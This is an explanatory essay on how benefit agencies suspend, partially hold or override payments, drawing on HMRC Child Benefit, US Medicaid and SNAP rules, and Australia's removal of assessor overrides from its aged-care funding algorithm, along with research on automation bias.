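A second error is easier to measure. The new law lacked a clause to protect the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, for people on the state pension or a veteran's pension. As a result, those who missed a review deadline for some other benefit wrongly lost the winter payment too. The ministry first counted 14,862 people affected, then found two groups it had missed, which brought the total to 16,270. It paid arrears of up to NZ$301 to single people and NZ$418 to couples.

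A staff member asked on 30 April about the stopped winter payments, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). Checking Evison's file more carefully would have helped Evison, but the winter payments needed a correction for the whole group.

### California and the Netherlands

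During the pandemic, criminals claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names. Around the turn of 2021, California's Employment Development Department stopped payment on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's screening had flagged as possibly fraudulent, and required claimants to verify their identity before it would pay them again. In 2022 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, reported that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. The rest were not necessarily fraudulent, since some genuine claimants may have given up or found other work.

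In 2014 the Dutch tax authority suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven, in a case it called CAF 11, and stopped the childcare benefit of parents who used the agency. It had not established that any particular parent had done something wrong. Parents had to send in evidence to get their benefit back, and some waited years for a decision.

In a 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, the Dutch National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families and found it disproportionately harsh. In 2019 an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the authority had shown institutional bias against the group, and recommended compensation, which the government agreed to pay. The compensation was for how the authority had treated the parents, so it does not show what share of them had been entitled to the benefit.

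### The argument for suspending first

An agency that writes to people before suspending their payments has to keep paying the whole cohort for several weeks, including people who do not qualify. It may never recover some of that money, for example from someone who has moved abroad or used a false name. The argument for suspending first is that this loss can be permanent, whereas an eligible person whose payments stop goes without the money only until the arrears are paid.

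Giving Child Benefit claimants notice before suspending their payments would have permanently lost HMRC little money. At 2026–27 rates, a month's payments are about £117 for one child and £195 for two. If HMRC had given all 9,300 ineligible claimants a month's notice and recovered none of the extra payments, it would have lost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, or 2% to 3% of the £60 million it says it saved. Nearly all of the savings came from ending claims that might have run for years, and HMRC could still have ended them a month later.

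This money comes to between £76 and £126 for each of the 14,400 eligible families. If the average harm to these families from losing the payments, plus the cost per family of HMRC's extra work, was greater than that, suspending first was a mistake even on purely financial grounds. If HMRC could have recovered half of the overpayments, the threshold falls to between £38 and £63.

Some families would have lost less than that. A couple with savings who got their money back within a fortnight after one phone call may have lost little, while a lone parent who missed the rent could have lost far more. HMRC also had to handle over 22,500 calls, though some people would have called even if they had only received a letter. Nobody measured the harm, so the calculation does not prove that suspending first was wrong in this case, but it does show that the policy had much less to gain than the £60 million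 suggests.

How quickly money is lost depends on the kind of fraud. HMRC has found that most Child Benefit errors arise because people do not report a change in their circumstances. In 2025 it stopped payments because of trips that some people had taken two or three years earlier, so another month of payments would have added little to the total loss. An early warning would not have helped an emigrant much either, since they could forge a bank statement just as easily after a suspension.

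The argument for suspending first is much stronger in California. A criminal who has claimed in someone else's name can withdraw the money at once, and the state is unlikely to find them. If the criminal chose the address on the claim, a letter asking whether it is genuine may only alert them. A short suspension while the claimant proves their identity therefore seems reasonable. It becomes harder to defend when the agency stops more than a million claims at once and cannot check them quickly, because hundreds of thousands of the people it has stopped paying are out of work.

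In an internal document, HMRC also gave a reason for immediate suspension that had less to do with the money, describing it as partly a way of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" (The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*). This reasoning has some merit, because people do ignore official letters and a missing payment is hard to ignore. HMRC had invited people to telephone interviews during the pilot, but dropped the idea because so few took part.

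But the second rollout keeps this advantage. HMRC still suspends payments, the stronger prompt, but only for people who have not answered the weaker one within a month. In the US, *Goldberg v. Kelly* goes further for welfare recipients by requiring the government to offer a hearing before it cuts off their payments.

HMRC also argued that its method was less of a burden than asking every Child Benefit claimant to confirm their eligibility regularly. It expected to affect less than 1% of recipients by mistake, and said they would face only a "small additional administrational burden". New Zealand's experience supports the first argument, since regular checks on everyone create a great deal of paperwork. But HMRC's estimate of the burden leaves out the income people would lose when their payments stopped. HMRC also compared its method with the wrong alternative, since it could have written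 to the same small group before stopping their payments.

The pilot gave HMRC some confidence in the travel data because the flag was right in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% HMRC usually found in its Child Benefit enquiries. That accuracy is a good reason to write to someone, but weak grounds for stopping their income if a letter would settle the question at the cost of a month's payment. New Zealand's missing replies were even weaker evidence, because an agency with a backlog cannot tell people who ignored its letter from people whose replies it has not opened. It should check its unopened mail before it suspends anyone. Most US states now do something similar in Medicaid, taking a case out of automatic closure when papers arrive.

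The harm also depends on how many people an agency suspends at once. If staff can lift a mistaken suspension within two days, the person may not miss a payment. HMRC's temporary staff, with more than 20,000 open cases, and New Zealand's ministry, with a backlog of forms, could not work that fast. An agency that has a good reason to suspend first should therefore limit each week's suspensions to the number its staff can check before the next payment is due.

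## Partial holds

If staff can check only a few hundred payments before the next payday, the agency can use partial holds to send the others out on time. It can remove the doubtful cases from a batch and release the rest. It can also split one person's benefit, paying the undisputed part while staff review the remainder. An agency can combine the two methods.

### Taking doubtful cases out of a batch

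The British office in the earlier example has 10,000 payments to send, forty of them doubtful because a reported change in rent never reached the payment system. Suppose the whole file is worth £7 million and the forty payments £30,000. A partial hold would work like this:

1. Staff mark each of the forty cases with the fact in doubt and the document that would settle it, such as a new tenancy agreement.
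2. The software moves those payments from the file to a separate list and leaves the rest of each person's record unchanged.
3. Staff recheck the totals. The file should now contain 9,960 payments worth £6,970,000. Any other result means that a payment has gone missing or that the software has removed the wrong one.
4. The office releases the 9,960 payments.
5. A clock starts for the other forty. The office tells each person why the payment is late, what to send and when to expect a decision.
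6. An official with the power to decide the case confirms the original amount or corrects it.
7. The payment joins a later run, after a check that the person has not already received it. Someone with rent due should not have to wait for the next monthly run, so the office also needs a way to send single payments.

The time limit is the easiest step to leave out, but without it, forty people could wait months with no money and no refusal to appeal. Lorna Pike would have a similar problem if the supervisor held her refusal. She might avoid an appeal, but she would receive no money until someone decided her claim.

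### Paying the undisputed part

Owen Price, an invented claimant, receives a basic allowance of £400 a month and a housing supplement of £600. A council record suggests that he has left his flat. The basic allowance depends only on his age, income and residence in the country, which nobody doubts. The office therefore pays him the £400 on the usual day and holds the £600. If he still rents the flat, he gets the £600 as arrears. If he has left, the office owes him nothing more and he has no debt to repay.

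Sometimes the office can pay more than the basic allowance. It should calculate the award under each answer the evidence leaves open, then pay the smallest amount.

| What staff doubt | Possible awards | Pay now | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Owen still rents the flat | £400 or £1,000 | £400 | £600 |
| Whether his rent is £500 or £600 | £900 or £1,000 | £900 | £100 |
| Whether he has a job that would reduce his award by £250 | £750 or £1,000 | £750 | £250 |
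| Whether someone has stolen his identity | £0 or £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |

The same method works for a couple with one joint award, such as Ana and Tom. While the agency checks whether Tom has a second job, it can pay them what they would receive if he had one.

The smallest possible award may still be too little to live on. Owen cannot pay £600 in rent from a £400 allowance, so if he is close to eviction the office may do better to pay him in full and check afterwards. It could also set a minimum payment for anyone whose identity is not in doubt, much as Revenue NSW told banks to leave a minimum sum in debtors' accounts.

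### The Medicaid rule on suspected fraud by providers

US Medicaid has a detailed rule on partial holds, 42 CFR 455.23. It covers payments to providers (the doctors, clinics and other businesses that bill the programme) and does not allow a state to suspend a patient's coverage. The current text is in *Program Integrity* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

A state must suspend all Medicaid payments to a provider once it finds a "credible allegation of fraud" and an investigation is pending, unless it has good cause to suspend only some payments or none. An allegation may come from a search of billing data, but the state must verify it and review the evidence case by case.

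Suppose a company runs a dental clinic and a transport service for patients, and investigators suspect it of billing for journeys that never took place. The state could stop paying for transport and continue to pay for dentistry. It would have to record in writing that this was enough to stop the suspect claims. The regulation accepts several other reasons for a narrower hold or no hold at all:

| Good cause | No suspension | Partial suspension |
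|---|---|---|
| A suspension would threaten patients' access to care, for example because the provider is the only doctor in the community | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's written evidence persuades the state | Yes | Yes |
| Law enforcement will not certify that the investigation is continuing | Yes | Yes |
| The state considers it best for Medicaid | Yes | Yes |
| Law enforcement asks the state not to suspend payments | Yes | No |
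| Another remedy would protect the money faster or more effectively | Yes | No |
| The allegation concerns only one type of claim or one part of the business | No | Yes |

The state can suspend payments without warning but must normally write to the provider within five days. Law enforcement can delay that letter for up to 90 days. In the letter, the state must describe the allegations in general terms, list which claims the suspension covers if it is partial, and invite written evidence. Under the Mississippi Administrative Code, a provider can also ask for a hearing on whether the state should lift the suspension or make it partial.

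The financial incentives favour a full suspension. Under a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, if a state should have suspended a provider but did not, and did not document good cause, it loses the federal share of what it paid that provider, except for some emergency care. A cautious official may therefore stop all payments even if a partial suspension would be better for patients.

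States have not always made much use of their power to suspend Medicaid payments. In the 2014 fiscal year, 41 of 56 Medicaid agencies reported ten or fewer suspensions, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges Appear to Limit States' Use of Medicaid Payment Suspensions* (2017). More recently, Maine suspended payments to five providers over fraud allegations in the summer of 2026 and cut ties with another 28 agencies (Mistler, *Maine DHHS sanctions Medicaid providers over fraud allegations*, 2026).

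An exception can also last too long. Schapitl and Veuger (2026), in *How Do Efforts to Crack Down on Providers Suspected of Medicaid Fraud*, describe a mental health provider in Washington, D.C., whose claims had grown unusually fast. The city suspended payments to the provider in October 2025 and resumed them two months later under a good-cause exception. Over the winter, auditors rejected 292 of 296 sampled claims, and the provider did not contest the result. The city still left the exception in place until September 2026. A partial suspension would have been little use because so few of the sampled claims were payable.

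### Continued benefits during an appeal

People who receive benefits can sometimes place a hold themselves. Under the Medicaid rules in the eCFR, someone who asks for a hearing before their coverage is due to end normally keeps it until the decision. If a state ends coverage for 5,000 people in one batch and 50 of them appeal in time, those 50 keep their coverage for now while the other terminations take effect. The state may end coverage before the decision if the hearing officer finds that the dispute is only about law or policy. The state ordinarily has 90 days to decide the case.

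SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, has a similar rule. The state must give at least ten days' notice before it cuts a household's benefits, according to the eCFR. A household that asks for a hearing within that period keeps its benefits at the old level unless it declines them on the hearing form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the state must treat a blank answer as a choice to keep the benefits. The protection lasts only until the household's current eligibility period expires, even if the state has not decided the appeal.

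For disability benefits, by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed the government in *Mathews v. Eldridge* to stop payments before a hearing. If the Social Security Administration decides that people no longer meet the medical requirements, a statute now lets them keep their payments through the first two stages of an appeal. But they must sign and return a separate form within fifteen business days, including time for the post. Someone who appeals on time but overlooks the form loses the payments during the appeal.

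| Programme | If the person appeals in time but does not mention payment | If the person loses the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Coverage continues | The state may recover the cost |
| SNAP | Benefits continue | The state must claim repayment |
| SSA disability benefits | Payments stop | SSA treats any continued payments as a debt |

Even people who returned the SSA form did not always get their money. For appeals decided between March 2018 and February 2022, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation for Disability Beneficiaries* (2023) estimates that SSA failed to pay almost $298 million to about 20,000 people who had asked for their benefits to continue. SSA received one man's completed forms ten days after the date of his notice, but an employee's mistake cost him and his child over $17,000 during the appeal.

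The auditors found errors in 47% of the 550 cases they sampled. About half of the errors concerned documentation, and 400 of the cases came from people who had lost their appeals, so the 47% is not an error rate for appeals in general.

Much less is known about Medicaid patients whose private health plan ends or reduces a treatment it had already approved. They too have the right to ask for the treatment to continue during an appeal, but states do not have to count how many do. *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, found that many patients in its focus groups had never heard of this right. Patients have as little as ten days to make the request, and the notice of the plan's decision often arrives several days into that period.

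### Urgent food assistance before full proof

An agency can also pay first and hold a later payment if the proof does not arrive. SNAP does this for households in urgent need. An ordinary application can take up to 30 days, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture, but these households must get their benefits within seven. They qualify if their monthly income is less than $150 and they have no more than $100 in cash or savings, or if their rent and utilities cost more than their income and savings combined. Some migrant and seasonal farmworkers also qualify.

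The rules in the eCFR require the state to confirm the applicant's identity before it pays. The state should try to check income, address and other facts within the seven days, but it cannot delay the benefits just because that proof is missing. Suppose a woman with $100 in monthly income and $40 in the bank applies on 10 June. The state must provide her June benefits by 17 June and can withhold July's until she proves her income. If she applies on 20 June, she gets the June and July benefits together and has until August to provide the proof.

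This limits the state's possible loss to less than two months of benefits. She can use the fast route again, but only after she supplies the missing proof or qualifies through the normal process.

The method suits small payments to people who need them immediately and whose identity the agency can confirm. It would have been riskier for California's pandemic unemployment claims, where the main doubt was whether claimants were who they said they were.

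### Authority and evidence for a hold

A hold is useful only if someone can place it before the money goes out. In Wisconsin, the health department's inspector general starts payment suspensions for Medicaid providers, according to the department's *Medicaid Payment Suspension Fact Sheet*. That is reasonable for a fraud case that could close a clinic, but it would be too slow for a clerk who discovers forty missing rent changes an hour before a payment run. A benefits agency could let any trained caseworker hold one payment for a few days. Longer holds could require a supervisor's approval, and holds on a whole cohort could require a senior official's.

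The agency should require stronger evidence for a hold that lasts longer or does more harm. A two-day pause might require only naming a fact that could be wrong and a way to check it. A high risk score alone does not meet even this standard. Before withholding someone's income for a month, the agency should verify the allegation, as states must do before they suspend a Medicaid provider.

Staff can still make errors when they decide cases one at a time. SSA can withhold benefits as a penalty from people who make false statements or fail to report relevant facts. A federal audit released in June 2026 found errors in 168 of 225 sampled cases referred for this penalty, according to the Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*. Not every referral leads to a penalty, so the finding does not mean that SSA wrongly withheld money from 168 people.

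### Time limits and silence

Suspensions of Medicaid providers are supposed to be temporary, but the rule sets no maximum length. They end when the authorities find too little evidence of fraud or when legal proceedings finish. Every three months the state must ask law enforcement to certify that the investigation is continuing, which keeps the case under review but does not require anyone to finish it. Fierce Healthcare's *Medicaid agencies struggle to stop payments to healthcare providers accused of fraud* reports that investigations can last for years and that a suspension may drive an innocent provider out of business. In Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, suspensions generally last at most 18 months, though the government can extend them, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*.

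Someone living on a benefit cannot wait nearly that long. Owen's office might give itself ten working days after he sends his tenancy agreement. Extending the hold should require a new reason and a different official's approval, since whoever placed it may be reluctant to admit that it was unnecessary.

If staff miss the deadline, the £600 should go out automatically. Owen has done what they asked, and if the hold continued, the agency would save money by falling behind. Likewise, if staff have not settled their doubts about a termination in time, the person should stay on the benefit until they do.

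It is harder to know what to do if Owen does not reply. HMRC now allows a month for a reply before it suspends Child Benefit, but people who miss a deadline may still be eligible. The *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) reports that in December 2024, 13% of adults aged 18 to 64 in families receiving SNAP said they had lost benefits in the past year because of problems renewing on time. It also cites an older study of selected states in which 17% to 28% of households left the programme and returned within four months. Many of these households had probably been eligible throughout.

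The office should therefore try a second way of reaching Owen before it ends the supplement, and keep paying the basic allowance, which does not depend on his answer. If it suspects someone has stolen his identity, it should refuse the claim if nobody replies, because paying by default would reward a thief for not replying. The real Owen would then need a quick way to reopen the claim.

### Complexity, debt and selective holds

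Partial holds give an agency more to keep track of. When someone loses a disability appeal, SSA's software stops their continued insurance payments automatically only if the case meets four conditions, including that the hearing office records the decision within 30 days. Otherwise an employee has to stop the payments by hand. The inspector general estimated that SSA could have avoided more than $68 million in overpayments by stopping payments on time. Software that tracks each hold's deadline and applies the default outcome when it passes would prevent some of these mistakes, but an agency with only a few doubtful cases a month may find it cheaper to have staff keep a list.

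Another objection is that the agency may never recover money it pays to someone who turns out to be ineligible. The sums can be large when appeals are slow. In the period the SSA auditors studied, 28,885 people on disability insurance kept their payments during an appeal they went on to lose. Their overpayments totaled about $756 million, or roughly $26,000 per person. Another 130,821 people on Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested benefit for elderly and disabled people, had overpayments of about $1.9 billion, or $14,500 per person.

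These debts also harm the people who owe them. MACPAC found that fear of having to repay the cost deters some patients from asking for their treatment to continue, although some officials and others it interviewed had never heard of a plan recovering it. SSA collects more aggressively. According to the Empire Justice Center, since April 2025 it has withheld half of a person's monthly benefit by default to recover most new overpayments in its retirement, survivors' and disability insurance programmes.

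This supports deciding faster and paying only the undisputed part when a person can manage on it. If Owen has left his flat, holding the £600 for two weeks is kinder than paying it for a year and demanding £7,200 back. If he hasn't, the delay may cost him a late fee, which the agency should repay.

An official who can hold individual cases can also use that power against people they dislike or distrust. Stopping a whole batch affects everyone in it, so many people are likely to complain. Holding only forty people from the batch attracts less attention, especially if they are poor or belong to an unpopular group.

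Selective holds can look political. In July 2026 the Trump administration paused $1 billion in Medicaid funding for California and Minnesota, citing concerns about fraud. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Trump administration pauses $1B in Medicaid payments to California, Minnesota*, reported that such pauses had so far affected only states led by Democrats. This does not prove that the choice was political, and the money held was for state governments, not individual claimants. But a government that holds funds selectively will find it hard to answer accusations of political bias unless it can show that it applied the same test to every state.

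A benefits agency can check for this by recording the reason for every hold and comparing similar cases. If 200 people have the same unprocessed rent change and staff hold only the 40 with foreign surnames, the agency will see the pattern in its records. The agency should also compare how often each group's holds end in the claimant's favour, because a rule can single out a group without anyone intending it, as HMRC's use of travel data did with families in Northern Ireland.

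## Overriding the result in a single case

An official needs an override when the facts on file are right but the result still looks wrong. In other doubtful cases, a hold is often enough because it gives staff time to check the facts. If Owen Price's tenancy agreement shows that he still rents his flat, staff correct the council's record and the system works out the right amount.

Since November 2025, Australia has not allowed overrides in individual decisions about ongoing home care for older people. An algorithm determines how much care the government will fund, and the assessor who spoke to the person cannot change the amount.

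### Four ways to change a result

In a hypothetical case, Joan Mercer, an 84-year-old who lives alone, applies for help at home. An assessor spends the morning with her and enters the answers into the assessment software. The software puts her at level 3 of 8, but the assessor had expected level 5.

| Action | Who starts it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an input | The assessor, or Joan if she spots the mistake | One of the answers, from which the algorithm recalculates the level |
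| Hold | An official | The timing of the decision |
| Override | An official with the authority to do it | The level, while the answers stay as they are |
| Appeal | Joan | Whatever the reviewer has the power to change |

If the assessor recorded that Joan showers alone, but her daughter helps her every day, correcting that answer may be enough. If the answers are accurate and level 3 is still too low, only an override or an appeal can help, and an appeal won't change the level if the reviewer must apply the same formula to the same answers.

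### How Australia removed the override

Support at Home is Australia's home care programme for older people. Assessors visit or phone each applicant and use software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to record details such as mobility, memory and how the person manages daily tasks. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another assigns a priority. An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision.

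The funding algorithm takes account of what a person can do, how well their existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex. This description comes from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law. In one email, an official explained that the programme's legal rules spell out the first two parts but leave out the regression equations (formulas fitted to data from earlier assessments) used for the third.

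Assessors originally expected to make the final decision. In a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, they could override the tool. HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) reports that guidance issued in May 2025 still gave assessors the option to accept or adjust the tool's results. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials later told a Senate hearing that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If both accounts are right, the guidance described a power that the government had decided to remove about a year earlier.

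The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing scheduled its new assessment manual for release on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. The override button stayed in the software, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, and not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department said this followed from section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level and, on its reading, does not allow any other result.

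Greg Pugh, a senior official, explained the policy reasons to the Senate hearing. Under the old system, people with similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors put 20% to 25% of home care packages at the highest level nationally, but up to 60% in some parts of the country. Pugh said that some people got more than they needed and that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up.

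At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what a delegate was for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. That is a useful check on the facts, but nobody judges whether level 3 is enough for Joan.

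The department had prepared an answer for assessors who asked how it knew the algorithm would be right without their judgement. The answer was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed those data for the department, had been much more cautious. Its review mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker.

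Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The size of the data set is therefore little indication of how well the algorithm handles someone with dementia.

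### Review requests, a Senate bill and the Ombudsman

By early June 2026, people had asked the department to review 989 decisions made since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92. Another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained.

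Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they are known to have either changed or confirmed. At the earlier Senate hearing, the department reported different decisions in 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%, but the 181 may have included withdrawn and invalid requests. On the same basis, the June figure would be 22%. These percentages do not show how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad result. They also do not separate mistaken answers from accurate answers that produced the wrong level.

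The government has cited the low number of reviews as evidence that the tool works. Even 989 requests would be less than 1% of decisions if assessments continued at the previous year's pace of more than 200,000. But critics point out in HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) that many older people and their families find the review process unfamiliar and hard to use. They also have only 28 days after receiving the decision to request a review.

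In June 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool and professional judgement contributed to the result. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 would have a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the bill. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect results.

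*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill despite opposition from the governing Labor Party. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight instead. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the government is blocking the bill in the House of Representatives. The bill had evidently not taken effect by 26 October, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no legal power to replace the tool's decisions.

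The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests, but the department only "noted" this recommendation. The Ombudsman's findings are the strongest official criticism of the system, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong.

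The Ombudsman also said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both may have been right, since the department understood the formula but had not fully published it. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce people's results.

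The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority is due in the first half of that year. A separate Senate inquiry into Support at Home was due to report on 24 November 2026, according to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025).

### Editing the answers

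While the bill was before the Senate, the department made assessments easier to correct. The software had previously locked the answers once the assessor finalised them, even if someone later found a mistake. From 29 June 2026, delegates could return an assessment for changes before making a decision, and see both the original and new results. These details come from training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround" that created extra work without fixing the underlying problem.

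The government also added an escalation route for complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao reports that here too, assessors can change the algorithm's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the route as sensible but asked for more detail on how people could appeal.

Joan benefits from editing the answers if the assessor forgot to record her daughter's help in the shower. If all the answers are accurate, an honest assessor has nothing to edit and Joan stays at level 3. Editing is therefore not an override, even when it changes her level.

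The distinction is less clear for answers that involve judgement. Suppose the form asks whether Joan needs "some" or "a lot of" help with meals, and a reasonable assessor could choose either. An assessor who picks "some", sees level 3 and changes the answer to get level 5 has in effect overridden the result. In June the department also announced a plan to show assessors more about how their answers affect the outcome. That should help them find mistakes, but it also makes it easier to choose answers that produce the level they want.

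Using edits in this way is worse than an open override. The record would overstate how much help Joan needs with meals, when the assessor's real concern might be that she lives alone and often falls. The department plans to use the tool's results to refine the algorithm, so it would learn from false answers. Applicants would also depend on finding an assessor willing to exaggerate. Since delegates can see the original and revised results, the department could look for assessors whose edits nearly always raise the level and ask what the algorithm is missing.

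### Whether officials can recognise a wrong result

People who want to remove overrides argue that assessors are inconsistent, may favour some applicants and tend to be generous with public money, so similar people end up with different amounts of care. They also assume that officials cannot reliably tell which results are wrong, in which case officials will replace good results about as often as bad ones.

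A software fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to test that assumption. Staff there use a statistical risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high and others were too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. The scores influenced staff, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

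The staff could compare the score with other information, including the caller's account and the family's records. An assessor who has spent up to three hours with Joan has a similar advantage, especially since the Australian algorithm does not use the notes that assessors type in free-text fields. But the Pennsylvania study concerned errors in a formula's input data, so it does not show that staff would notice if the formula itself gave too little weight to something.

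Research on bail in the US is less encouraging about overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An agency could use a finding like this to decide whose overrides need a second opinion, instead of banning all overrides.

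A more recent experiment in Wisconsin had a different result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a bail case. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool would have made them less accurate. Whether overrides help evidently depends on the tool and the person using it, so an agency has to test overrides with its own tool and staff.

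That is easier for bail than for home care, because a court can see whether someone it released returned for trial. Nobody automatically finds out whether level 5 was right for Joan. A department could ask a panel of clinicians to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results, then compare their assessments with those results. Without a comparison like this, neither the government nor its critics can say how many results an override would improve.

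### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It weakens the case for relying on overrides, because an official who defers to the system will rarely override it, and least often in the cases where an override would help.

In a medical experiment, wrong suggestions sharply reduced even experts' accuracy. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when they should have rejected it.

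Training in AI does not remove the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors received six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Those who got sound advice throughout scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

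The evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that some apparent deference to computers is ordinary deference to advice, which an agency would also face if it replaced its algorithm with a specialist. The finding does not show that participants judged either kind of advice well.

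### Inconsistent assessors

Australia's figures are a reasonable sign of inconsistency, but they do not prove it. Areas where 60% of packages were at the highest level may have had more generous assessors or older and sicker applicants. To separate these explanations, the department could have had two assessors independently assess the same people.

Removing the override also leaves much of the inconsistency in place. The same algorithm will give Joan different levels if one assessor records that she needs help with meals and another does not. Officials told the Senate that assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone, where they cannot watch someone get out of a chair. The algorithm draws on up to eleven clinical tests, whose error rates compound when assessors use them together, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If each test were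 right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all eleven would be right for 57% of people. In practice, few people need all eleven, and many errors would be too small to change the funding level.

An experiment with unemployment claims in Colorado suggests that software may reduce inconsistency without taking the decision away from staff. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built to draft follow-up questions when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. Adjudicators could edit, delete or add questions. A randomised trial on real past claims compared adjudicators working alone, adjudicators using the tool, and the tool alone. A quality assurance team assessed the results.

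Adjudicators liked the tool, and their work with it was much better than the historical record, but it was no better or faster than that of adjudicators in the trial who had no AI help. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the tool. The tool may have reduced differences between adjudicators, which is the benefit Australia wanted from its algorithm. However, the trial tested the questions that staff ask and had no mandatory result for them to override.

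### Favouring some claimants

Overrides, like selective holds, make favouritism possible. Bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence of this. A reform there recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override that recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

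By contrast, staff at the Allegheny County hotline reduced racial disparity. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what would have happened if staff had always followed the algorithm. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20 percentage points under the algorithm alone, but staff reduced it to 9. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

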